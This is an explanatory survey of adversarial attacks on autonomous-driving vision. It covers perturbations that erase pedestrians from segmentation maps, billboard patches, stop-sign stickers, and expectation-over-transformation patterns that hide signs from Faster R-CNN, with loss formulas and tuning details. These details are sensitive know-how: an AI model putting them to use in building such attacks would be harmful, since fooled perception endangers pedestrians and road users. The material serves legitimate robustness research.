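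In the table, the attack has halved the IoU of the road class, but both pedestrian pixels are still classified correctly. An attack on all pixels at once doesn't give extra weight to these two, even though they matter most to a driver.

### White-box scores and transfer

The reweighting makes little difference against an ordinary network, because ordinary projected gradient descent already destroys nearly all of its accuracy. Gu, Zhao and colleagues attacked PSPNet on Cityscapes with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Ten steps of ordinary projected gradient descent lowered its mIoU from 73.98% to 0.96%, and 100 steps lowered it to 0.27%. DeepLabv3, another widely used convolutional network, fell from 73.82% to 1.07% after 10 steps and 0.44% after 100.

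The number of attack steps matters more when the network was trained on adversarial examples. One such PSPNet had an mIoU of 28.8 after ten steps but only 3.95 after 100, so a ten-step test would have greatly overstated its robustness. SegPGD does the same damage in fewer steps, which makes it more useful for measuring robustness than for breaking an undefended network.

In 2017, Xie and colleagues caused near-total segmentation failure on 736 everyday photographs. The score of an FCN with a VGG backbone (the convolutional network that computes the feature map) fell from 65.49 to 4.09, but only to 65.47 when they shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns. They judged detectors harder to attack than segmentation networks because a detector has many more possible boxes than an image has pixels, but their results are mixed. With a VGG backbone, the attack took an average of 54 rounds against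 the segmentation network and 41 against Faster R-CNN. With smaller backbones, it took 32 rounds for segmentation and 47 for detection.

The backbone also strongly influenced whether a perturbation transferred. The table shows how perturbations computed on the VGG version of FCN affected three other segmentation networks.

| Network attacked | Original mIoU | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FCN with VGG, more training images | 67.09 | 16.36 |
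| DeepLab with VGG | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| DeepLab with ResNet-101 | 76.11 | 73.98 |

Perturbations also transferred between detection and segmentation. One computed on Faster R-CNN with VGG lowered the score of the segmentation network with VGG from 54.87 to 43.06 on a subset of the photographs. One computed on the segmentation network lowered the detector's mAP from 68.88 to 56.33. Both drops were larger than the drop when a perturbation was transferred between two Faster R-CNNs with different backbones. If a car's detector and segmentation network share a backbone to save computing time, they may therefore fail together, and the planner could not treat one as an independent check on the other.

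### Erasing pedestrians and imposing a scene

Some attackers want a particular mistake, not just any wrong map. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to remove people from a network's maps of Cityscapes scenes and leave everything else unchanged. They took the network's map of the unaltered image and replaced each "person" pixel with the class of the nearest pixel that was not a person. In the eight-pixel map, both pedestrian pixels would become road. They then altered the image in small gradient steps to move the network's output towards the edited map.

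With a bound of about 10 brightness levels, Fischer and colleagues' attack hid over 85% of the person pixels on average and preserved over 97% of the background. The network was an FCN-8s with a modest score of 55.5%. In a second test, they kept the perturbation only where it fell on people. It still hid most of the person pixels at larger bounds but fewer at small ones. The surroundings evidently helped, but the pixels on the person mattered most, which suggests that a pattern on a nearby wall would be less effective.

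Those perturbations were specific to each image. Metzen and colleagues computed a universal perturbation from many training scenes and tested it on 500 others. They tried to make the network output one fixed map, that of a street in Mönchengladbach, whatever the camera had recorded. Separately, they tried to erase all pedestrians and leave the rest of the map unchanged.

| Bound (brightness levels) | Pixels that took the fixed scene's label | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background preserved while hiding pedestrians |
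|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Hiding pedestrians required a change to the loss because they occupy so few pixels. When every pixel counted equally, the attack preserved 96% of the background but hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues gave the pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 and the background 0.0001, which produced the figures in the table. They also dropped any pixel from the loss once the network gave it the desired label with a confidence above 0.75, because such pixels would otherwise weaken the attack on the rest. SegPGD later addressed the same problem for attacks without a chosen target.

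At a perturbation bound of 10, 14% of the background changed class, or roughly 70,000 pixels on a 1,024 × 512 map. Metzen and colleagues noted that the maps looked uneven and would probably make a person suspicious. They had a stationary surveillance camera in mind for the fixed scene, which would be even harder to pass off as real in a moving car, where the map should change from frame to frame.

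The universal perturbation for the fixed scene transferred only partly to PSPNet. It lowered the network's IoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output matched the intended street with an IoU of just 9.5%. An attacker without access to a car's network might therefore be able to corrupt its segmentation map but not choose what the map shows. The drop is far larger than the one Xie and colleagues measured on DeepLab with ResNet-101, probably in part because the perturbation was stronger. Xie and colleagues' perturbation changed the image by less than one brightness level on average, while Metzen and colleagues allowed a change of 10.

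### Which networks resist, and at what image size

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compared eight architectures on everyday photographs and Cityscapes. To allow for differences in accuracy, it reported the IoU ratio, a network's IoU on attacked images as a percentage of its IoU on the originals. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, were more robust than plain stacks of layers such as VGG. Size gave little protection, as E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of weights, was affected about as much as a network with 513 megabytes. On the everyday photographs, PSPNet had the highest accuracy, but DeepLab v2 kept more of its accuracy under attack.

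One of the tested networks consists of a front end and an added module that gathers context from a wider area of the image. The module made the network more accurate on ordinary images but slightly less robust on Cityscapes at every attack strength.

They found that perturbations of at most a quarter of a brightness level reduced every network's IoU by at least 9%. This has little practical meaning for a camera, because an image file stores whole levels and rounding would remove most of such a perturbation.

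DeepLab v2 resisted attacks partly because it processed each image at three sizes and kept the most confident label for each pixel. Arnab and colleagues computed attacks at full size and tested them at other sizes. The table shows the IoU ratio for versions of DeepLab v2 with a ResNet backbone under an iterative attack with a bound of 8.

| Image size the network processes | Attack computed at full size | Attack computed for all three sizes |
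|---|---|---|
| Full size | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| 75% | 89.9% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| All three combined | 91.9% | 21.5% |

Shrinking the image by half almost completely undid an attack that had destroyed 84.5% of the score at full size. Little of that protection remained when the attacker knew the design and included all three sizes in the calculation. Combining the three sizes then raised the ratio only from 15.5% to 21.5% (right-hand column).

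The attack lowered DeepLab v2's absolute IoU to 15.5, but random JPEG compression of the attacked image raised it to 47.7, and random blur raised it to 43.5. Arnab and colleagues then averaged the gradient over many random versions of each operation, a technique called expectation over transformation. This brought the IoU back down to 19.7 with JPEG compression and 18.4 with blur. The attack didn't always stay effective against an operation left out of the averaging. A perturbation computed for JPEG compression left an IoU of 50.0 when the network received the image in grey instead.

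They also found false robustness in segmentation networks that include a conditional random field, a step that encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to take the same label. The step appeared to protect against untargeted attacks because it made the network's output so confident that the loss had almost no gradient for the attacker to follow. A perturbation computed on the same network without the step did more damage to the complete network than one computed on the complete network itself.

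The size results matter for printed patterns because a billboard's width in the image doubles each time the car's distance from it halves. Within a few seconds, the network would process a pattern computed for one size at many other sizes.

### Patches on billboards

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial patches on networks designed for live video, first in edited photographs, then in a simulator and finally on a real street. The patches were meant to cause as many errors as possible, with no particular target.

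The loss left out the patch's own pixels. Otherwise the attack could have reduced the score by making the network mislabel the billboard. For the remaining pixels, the method separated correct from wrong ones, as SegPGD does, but combined the gradients of the two groups in another way:

$$g = \gamma \, \frac{g_{\text{correct}}}{\lVert g_{\text{correct}} \rVert} + (1-\gamma) \, \frac{g_{\text{wrong}}}{\lVert g_{\text{wrong}} \rVert}$$

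Dividing each gradient by its length prevents the mislabeled pixels from dominating because their gradient is larger. The weight γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that the network still labels correctly, which would be 5/8 in the eight-pixel example. As more pixels flip, γ falls, and the attack gives more weight to keeping the flipped pixels mislabeled. The weighting therefore depends on the attack's progress, not on the step number.

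Nesti and colleagues computed patches on 250 Cityscapes images and tested them on the 500 validation images. Patches computed for one fixed position and lighting did the most damage on those images, but had no adversarial effect when placed on billboards in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Patches computed with expectation over transformation were weaker on Cityscapes but still had a quite limited effect in CARLA. Someone choosing patches by their effect on edited photographs would therefore have picked the ones that fail in a three-dimensional scene.

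For a third kind of patch, Nesti and colleagues took the exact positions of a chosen billboard and the camera in every image from the simulator, and used them to project the patch onto the board with the correct perspective during optimisation. This worked better than random placement, but it requires a lot of preparation, because the attacker has to photograph the site from many viewpoints and know the camera's position and optics for each picture. They did not test whether a patch optimised in the simulator would work at the corresponding real place.

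For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues collected images in their own city, optimised a patch on them, printed it on a billboard and ran the networks on new pictures of it. The patch had some effect, but much less than in the digital tests. They concluded that the results cast doubt on the practical relevance of adversarial attacks on segmentation networks for driving. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) contrasts this outcome with classification and detection, where patches had corrupted the output more easily.

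The same group, Rossolini and colleagues, then measured more thoroughly how far a patch's effects reach. They tested ICNet, DDRNet and BiSeNet, three real-time networks that combine context and detail in different ways, and added attacks with several patches and attacks that try to make one class disappear. Two patches did more damage than one because their effects combined. Attacks using the ordinary cross-entropy loss worked poorly on regions far from the patch, and the group's own loss worked better. Even so, the errors often stayed around the patch, both on edited photographs and in the street.

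This seems to conflict with Nakka and Salzmann's finding that a change in one area of an image can alter the segmentation of distant objects. Rossolini and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used slower networks, whose many context modules may make them more vulnerable, and that real-time networks usually omit most of those modules. The earlier perturbations also existed only in the image file. Both differences would limit how far from a printed patch the segmentation changes.

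If errors stay close to the patch, its position determines what an attacker can achieve. A patch on a wall might corrupt the labels for the wall, the pavement below it and perhaps a person standing directly in front, but it would have little effect on the labels for somebody crossing the road 10 metres away. A patch on the back of a lorry or on a pedestrian's coat would be much closer to the pixels that affect the car's path.

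### Newer networks

These measurements come from convolutional networks, mostly designed before 2022. Research on patches has continued with similar networks and data. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses Cityscapes and PIDNet-L, a later real-time network, to study whether a patch made for one model also works on others. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues study damage to only part of an image, whether natural or caused by an attacker, because earlier comparisons had mostly corrupted the whole image.

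The older results may not carry over to large transformers such as DINOv3. Results for white-box attacks on the whole image probably do, since detection transformers lost most of their accuracy to the same kind of attack. It is harder to predict how far a patch's effect would spread. Because attention draws on the entire image, a patch might affect distant pixels more easily than in a small convolutional network. But a large network trained on far more varied images might be less affected by a strange billboard. Tests on ICNet or BiSeNet can't show which effect would be stronger.

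### What a wrong map would do to a drive

A driving system can use the map to find the drivable area, which is the connected region of road ahead, and to find obstacles that stand in it. Many errors make no difference to either. If the network labels a tree as a building or a cyclist as a pedestrian, the car still has to stay clear of it. Four kinds of error could change the planned path:

- person or vehicle labelled as road, which removes an obstacle
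- pavement or verge labelled as road, which extends the drivable area beyond the kerb
- road labelled as a vehicle, wall or person, which may cause needless braking or swerving
- an obstacle with its lower edge missing, which can put it at the wrong distance

A perturbation that erases only a pedestrian's legs from the segmentation map can make the pedestrian seem farther away. A simple way to estimate distance from one camera is to assume flat ground and measure how far below the horizon an object's lowest pixel lies. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,100 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead then appear 1,100 × 1.5 / 30 = 55 rows below the horizon. If a perturbation relabels the legs as road up to a height of 0.8 metres, the lowest remaining "person" pixel is only about 26 rows below the horizon. The same formula then gives a distance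 of 64 metres, over twice the true distance, even though more than half of the pedestrian is still on the map. A system with another source of distance, such as a laser scanner, could detect the conflict.

Such errors barely change the mIoU, since this pedestrian would cover only about 0.2% of a map of 1,024 × 512 pixels. An attack that relabeled a tenth of the buildings as vegetation could change many times more pixels without affecting how the car drives.

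None of these segmentation studies connected the attacked network to a vehicle's steering and brakes. Nesti and colleagues used CARLA to produce images with realistic perspective and scored the segmentation maps with mIoU and pixel accuracy, but they did not use the maps to drive a simulated car. Their results cover individual frames and do not show how often a patch would change a planned path or how long the change would last as the car approached.

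Tests on real vehicles have also kept the attacked networks from controlling the car. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three networks that predict a car's future path on an Audi Q8 at urban intersections. They perturbed the list of 97 numbers that describes the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users, rather than the camera images. Ten steps of projected gradient descent moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres, compared with errors below 0.08 metres without an attack. The car never followed those paths because they were not fed to its controls. The experiment indicates how far a planned path can shift when the description of the scene is slightly wrong, but an attacker with a billboard would first have to cause that particular error through the camera and the segmentation network.

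## Why the first printed patterns failed at changing distances

Tests on stop signs started a dispute about how much of an adversarial pattern's effect survives in the street, years before anyone printed a billboard to fool segmentation networks. In 2017, one group of researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a speed limit sign in most of their photographs. Another group drove towards altered stop signs with a detector running in the car, and the detector recognised them about as well as unaltered prints. The groups had tested different networks and patterns, and they disagreed about what the results meant for cars.

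### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) attacked a small classifier that sorts pictures of American road signs into 17 classes. The classifier takes 32 × 32 pixel images that show little besides the sign, so someone has to crop the sign out of the camera's picture first. A car would need a detector to do this, and Evtimov and colleagues left attacks on detectors to future work.

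Their method starts with photographs of the sign from several distances and angles and in different light. It then searches for a single pattern δ that works in all of them, by minimising

$$\lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J\left(f(x_i + M\delta),\, y^*\right)$$

The last term is the average loss over k photographs xᵢ, where f is the classifier and y* is the label the attacker wants, here "Speed Limit 45". A pattern that works in only one photograph has a high average loss. The first term keeps the change small, NPS penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce, and the mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign.

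Evtimov and colleagues chose where to place the stickers by first letting the pattern cover the whole sign while penalising the number of changed pixels. The changes gathered in a few small regions, and they then computed rectangular stickers for those regions. They also tried stickers in the shape of the words "LOVE HATE", which a passer-by might take for graffiti, and a full-size poster of a stop sign with a faint pattern all over it.

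The researchers photographed each version from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. For the drive-by tests, a team member held the sign up in a mostly empty car park while a car with a camera drove towards it. They took every tenth frame of the video, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on the cropped image.

| Alteration | Read as "Speed Limit 45", stationary camera | Read as "Speed Limit 45", drive-by |
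|---|---|---|
| Poster with a faint pattern | 100% | 100% |
| "LOVE HATE" stickers | 66.7% | not tested |
| Rectangular stickers | 100% | 84.8% |

The classifier labelled the unaltered sign correctly every time. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, misclassified a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit 80 sign in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

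These patterns still worked from farther away. The "LOVE HATE" stickers worked every time at 15 feet or more, and all five of their failures came at 10 feet or less. In the drive-by tests, the classifier recognised the sign with rectangular stickers only within about 5 feet, which is too late for a car to stop.

### Three attacks on YOLO

Earlier the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign, and computed three perturbations for each crop against an early version of YOLO. They used the fast gradient sign method, a 20-step iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. For the fast gradient sign method, they allowed changes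 of 51 brightness levels, a fifth of the whole range. Changes that large are easy to see, but the group wanted to give the attacks every chance of working.

They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. If a printed sign fills the 21-centimetre width of the page, it looks as large at these distances as a real sign 76 centimetres wide would from about 1.8 and 5.4 metres. The table shows how many of the prints YOLO recognised as stop signs, and what Lu and colleagues called the destruction rate.

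| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative attack cut the detection rate from 65% for clean prints to 29%. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, lowering the rate from 28% to 27%.

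The destruction rate comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It is the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after some change to the image, such as printing and photographing it:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k)\,\overline{C}(X^k_{adv})\,C(T(X^k_{adv}))}{\sum_{k} C(X^k)\,\overline{C}(X^k_{adv})}$$

Xᵏ is a clean image, Xᵏ with the subscript adv is its altered version, and T stands for printing and photographing. C is 1 if the network recognises the image and 0 if it does not, and C̄ is the reverse. The denominator counts the images that the network recognised when clean but got wrong when altered on screen. The numerator counts how many of these it recognised again in the photograph. If a network gets 40 images wrong because of an attack but recognises 10 of them when photographed, the destruction rate is 25%.

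Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial examples made to fool an image classifier. When each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels, 12.5% of the examples from the fast gradient sign method no longer fooled the classifier after this process, compared with 72% of those from an iterative attack that aimed for the least likely class. They suggested that iterative methods rely on subtler patterns, which a camera is more likely to lose.

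The percentages from Lu and colleagues appear to have a different denominator, the number of clean prints that YOLO recognised at the same distance. On that reading, the iterative attack's 32% at 0.5 metres is 21 of 65 prints, and its 86% at 1.5 metres is 24 of 28. The attack therefore still hid 44 of the 65 signs at 0.5 metres, but only 4 of the 28 at 1.5 metres. Ian Goodfellow, the co-inventor of the fast gradient sign method, similarly said in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector.

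For a road test, Lu and colleagues printed three of the stop signs and their altered versions at a larger size and attached them to a real stop sign one at a time. They drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen and YOLO running on two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread an altered sign. In one drive it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right, and they attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes. They described the drives but gave no detection rates. At two frames a second, a car at 30 mph covers 6.7 metres between frames, so a single approach at that speed would provide only a handful of useful images.

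### Blur, angle and a vote over frames

Lu and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the camera's fixed number of pixels, which makes a distant sign lose its fine detail. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,100 pixels, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is about 167 pixels wide at 5 metres and 84 at 10 metres. If an attacker computes a pattern of one-pixel stripes for the view from 5 metres, alternately 51 levels brighter and 51 levels darker than the sign, each pixel at 10 metres covers two stripes and the changes cancel. A blotch 20 pixels wide at 5 metres would still be 10 pixels wide at 10 metres and 5 pixels wide at 20 metres.

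If the first patterns failed because they were too fine, a coarser pattern should work better at a distance, and one of the July results suggests this. Lu and colleagues also computed perturbations on a road-sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns, and showed 30 of these prints to YOLO. With the fast gradient sign method, YOLO recognised 47% of the altered prints at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres it recognised 7% of the altered prints and 30% of the clean ones. The attack was stronger at the longer distance, though the last two percentages represent only 2 and 9 prints out of 30. Lu and colleagues accepted that a perturbation works best at a particular distance, which need not be the closest. The large stickers that worked from 15 feet outwards are also consistent with this explanation.

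Distance can break a pattern even without much blur. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, OpenAI's reply to the July paper, used a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". Such a small change causes almost no blur, but it slightly shifts the pattern relative to the pixel grid for which the attacker computed it.

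There was much less evidence on angle. In the laboratory, Lu and colleagues moved a camera around a clean and an altered print of the sign. YOLO misclassified the altered sign as a toilet at one angle from about 20 centimetres away, but recognised it from the other angles. The researchers called this a simple experiment and said the effect of angle needed a proper test.

They also argued that a car would not have to rely on any single frame. Its software could accept a stop sign if the detector had found one in most of the recent frames. Since the attacks were weak at a distance, the detector would correctly find the sign in many frames early in the car's approach.

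By the group's own figures, the vote would have worked badly even without an attack. YOLO found only 28% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, and a majority vote will usually miss a sign that the detector finds in 28% of frames. The figures count different prints rather than successive frames of one sign, so they don't measure the vote's real failure rate, but they show that the proposal needed a better detector. A rolling vote also drops old frames, so when the car gets close, the vote uses only frames from the distances at which the iterative attack hid most signs. A car that keeps a sign in memory after detecting it once, as some production cars were later found to do, would not have this problem.

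### How much the July experiment could show

The attacks had a weakness that had little to do with detectors. Lu and colleagues computed each perturbation on one image and included nothing in the loss to make it work at other sizes or angles. Evtimov and colleagues, by contrast, had averaged their loss over many photographs. Nicolas Papernot, an early researcher on adversarial examples, told Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker would probably design the pattern for different angles from the start. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) reproduced the fragility that the July paper described, then overcame it on a classifier with expectation over transformation.

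The loss was also a poor fit for YOLO. Lu and colleagues pushed every number in YOLO's output towards nearly zero, including the box coordinates and the scores for all other classes, rather than lowering only the scores of the boxes around the sign. They conceded that much of the optimization went into changes unrelated to the stop sign, which may have weakened their examples. They left targeting only the stop-sign score to later work.

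Another weakness is that the group computed the perturbations on close crops, which YOLO handled much worse than the photographs used to test the attack. On screen, YOLO recognised only 11 of the 100 clean crops, probably because they lacked the background, so the attack had no detection to suppress in the other 89. When the group printed the signs and photographed them against a background, YOLO found 65 of the clean ones.

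YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so even a perfect hiding attack could have lowered detection by only 28 points. The iterative attack came nowhere near that, so it did fail at this distance. But with 100 prints, differences of a few points could be due to chance, including the odd result that YOLO detected more of the L-BFGS prints than of the clean ones.

The A4 test also didn't cover the distances that matter most for braking. The prints simulated a sign at most about 5.5 metres away, little more than a third of a car's braking distance at 30 mph. The iterative attack's success at the equivalent of 1.8 metres would hardly help an attacker, because the car should already have stopped by then. Only the drives covered longer distances, and they produced no rates.

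### The stickers in front of two detectors

In October 2017, the Illinois group ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of altered stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues had published, and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the signs with posters and stickers about as well as real ones. YOLO lost small, distant signs earlier than Faster R-CNN did, but it did better on the full-resolution videos that Evtimov and colleagues supplied on request. Lu and colleagues again gave no detection rates, and wrote that the effects were too strong to need significance tests.

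The October test was good evidence that copying those stickers would not reliably fool a detector, but weaker evidence that detectors are hard to fool. Evtimov and colleagues had computed the stickers to fool a small sign classifier, so the test was a transfer attack on two very different networks. COCO, the dataset used to train YOLO, also has a class for stop signs but none for speed limit signs. YOLO therefore could not have labeled the stop sign as a speed limit sign, which was the mistake the stickers were designed to cause, though it could still have missed the sign.

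### What a close crop removes

The October paper's more lasting contribution is its argument about cropping. Evtimov and colleagues treated their procedure as a test at many distances and angles. Lu and colleagues replied that cropping the sign neatly and resizing the crop removes most of this variation before the network processes the image.

In images from the same 1,100-pixel camera, the stop sign is about 550 pixels wide at 5 feet and 69 pixels wide at 40 feet. Cropping and resizing to 32 × 32 pixels makes it about 32 pixels wide at both distances. Even the distant view has more detail than the classifier can use, so the eightfold change in distance has almost no effect on the input. Kurakin and colleagues processed their photographs in a similar way. Their software used codes in the corners of each printed page to straighten the photograph and return every picture to its original size.

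A detector's boxes are often off-centre, and a box of exactly the right size can be a third of its width too far to one side and still pass at an IoU of 0.5. Lu and colleagues expected these shifts to disrupt a pattern, because it would appear at a different place in the box each time. They also pointed out that a detector has access to the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes. An attacker can influence only 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture, while each cell in the YOLO version they described covers 64 × 64, or 4,096.

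They had no exact description of how Evtimov and colleagues had cropped the signs, so they inferred a close crop from the published pictures and from how well it would explain the results. The inference is plausible, but the crop did not remove every effect of angle. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that their rectangular stickers became narrower after resizing when the camera was at a steep angle, so they made the stickers wider.

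Later work by the sticker group supports the claim that detectors are harder to attack. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues reported that they had to simulate a wider range of conditions for detectors than for classifiers, probably because a detector uses more of the surroundings. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) adds that earlier attacks involved objects that filled much of the image and hardly changed position in it.

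### From failed attacks to a claim about all attacks

Both Illinois papers address whether any pattern could fool a detector from most distances and angles. Their experiments could not answer this question, because the failure of one attack does not show that others would fail. Their general answer relies on a theoretical argument in the October paper.

Lu and colleagues reasoned that adversarial examples must be rare among ordinary images, because neural networks would otherwise do badly in normal tests. A sign that fools a network from every viewpoint, however, produces a continuous family of adversarial images, because the camera can change its distance and two angles independently. They asked why a network's rare errors should follow the movements of a camera so closely. One possible answer is that training on many views of the same objects teaches the network to treat those views alike,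 so it repeats its errors across views as well. They thought this explanation would need strong evidence, and considered it simpler to assume that cropping had removed the effects of viewpoint.

The argument makes a robust pattern surprising but doesn't rule one out. Even if such patterns are rare among ordinary images, an attacker can use a gradient to search for them. By October, OpenAI had also provided a counterexample for classifiers, with cat pictures that stayed adversarial when enlarged and rotated. Lu and colleagues objected that the version that survived both changes had obviously been tampered with. Visible tampering matters if the attacker has to escape notice, but a car with nobody watching the road could still miss an obviously altered sign.

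The group's statements were more careful than the title of the July paper. The paper concluded that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances, and David Forsyth, one of its four authors, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed". In October the group wrote that they did not claim detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool one. They thought it more likely that someone would find a pattern that worked occasionally, under the right conditions. Two months later, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* a printed stop sign that Faster R-CNN failed to detect in a drive-by video. They called the existence of such examples "surprising".

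## Patterns optimised to survive distance, angle and light

For the stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed in December 2017, Lu and colleagues computed one pattern for many video frames at once, instead of fitting it to a single picture as they had for the A4 prints that failed in July. This is a form of expectation over transformation, the technique that had kept OpenAI's cat pictures adversarial when enlarged and rotated. Later printed attacks on detectors also use it.

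### Averaging over simulated views

In each round of the optimisation, the attacker's software pastes the current pattern into several background pictures at random sizes, positions, angles and brightness levels. It runs the detector on all of them and changes the pattern to reduce the average loss. In the notation of Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, with simpler letters, the attacker solves

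$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{b \sim B,\; t \sim T}\left[ L\big(f(M_t(b, p)),\, y'\big) \right] + c\,\lVert p - o \rVert^2$$

Here p is the pattern, o the ordinary sign, b a background from the collection B, and t a transformation drawn at random from the range T. The operation Mₜ transforms the pattern and pastes it into the background, f is the network, and y′ is the label the attacker wants. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all possible draws, which the software estimates from a small batch in each round.

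For Faster R-CNN, the loss L is itself an average over all the region proposals. The step that prunes near-duplicate proposals has no usable gradient, so in every round Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed and computed the gradient through the second stage alone.

The invented scores below show how averaging changes the choice of pattern. The detector reports a stop sign if its score is at least 0.25.

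| Stop-sign score | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Fine pattern | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Coarse pattern | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

An attacker optimising for the view from 5 metres would choose the fine pattern, while one optimising for the average across views would choose the coarse one. The coarse pattern hides the sign at 10 metres and beyond, but the detector still finds the sign at 5 metres, so a low average does not guarantee success in every view.

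The method addresses the July objection that a distant camera loses fine detail. When the simulation shrinks the sign, each image pixel becomes the average of several neighbouring points on the pattern. The gradient at that pixel pushes all those points in the same direction, so the optimisation produces blotches instead of thin stripes. Lu and colleagues' results fit this account. When they removed fine detail from their digitally altered images by halving the resolution and enlarging them again, the detector found the sign in all ten images whose perturbation they had computed for a single view, but in only 27 of the 260 with patterns computed for many views.

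A pattern is optimised to survive only the changes that the attacker simulates. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion of a sign seen from a steep angle, and Faster R-CNN recognised all six of their printed designs from 5 feet away at 60 degrees. The attacker must also choose how often to sample each condition. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) got its best results when 20% of the simulated signs took up 1% to 10% of the image's width and the rest took up 10% to 50%. Including small signs made the pattern more effective at a distance, but it also made it hard to find a direction in which to optimise the pattern.

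### Ink, smoothness and visibility

The 2017 sticker attack on sign classifiers penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Zhao and colleagues noticed that printers reproduce muted colours more accurately than vivid ones, so they used the simpler rule of capping every pixel's saturation.

The sticker group's 2018 attack on detectors, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, added a term for smoothness called total variation:

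$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} \left| p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j} \right| + \left| p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j} \right|$$

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of brightness values 100, 150, 100, 150 has a total variation of 150, while the same values in the order 100, 100, 150, 150 have a total variation of 50. The group's earlier penalty limited only the size of the change, and it produced pixelated patterns that became less effective as the camera moved away. Using total variation made the patterns effective from farther away.

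Robust patterns are also easier to see. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a larger constant c means a heavier penalty for departing from an ordinary sign. They photographed their prints indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). They designed one pattern to make Faster R-CNN label the stop sign as a person. The bolder version of this pattern kept the detector from recognising the stop sign in 14 of the 15 photographs. A fainter version, with c doubled, did so in two.

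Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. They accepted that a person would probably notice the pattern and might guess its purpose, but argued that a driver would still stop, whereas a system that relied on the detector might not.

### Two tests on Faster R-CNN

For the December 2017 attack, Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each video. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame so the software could place the pattern at the right size and perspective. They optimised the pattern on 12 of the videos and kept the rest for checking and testing.

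All three patterns worked when pasted into video. The researchers then printed them at full size, 30 inches (76 centimetres) wide, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed them from a passing car. A clean sign nearby, only 20 inches wide, served as a comparison.

| Pattern | Altered sign detected | Smaller clean sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
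| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

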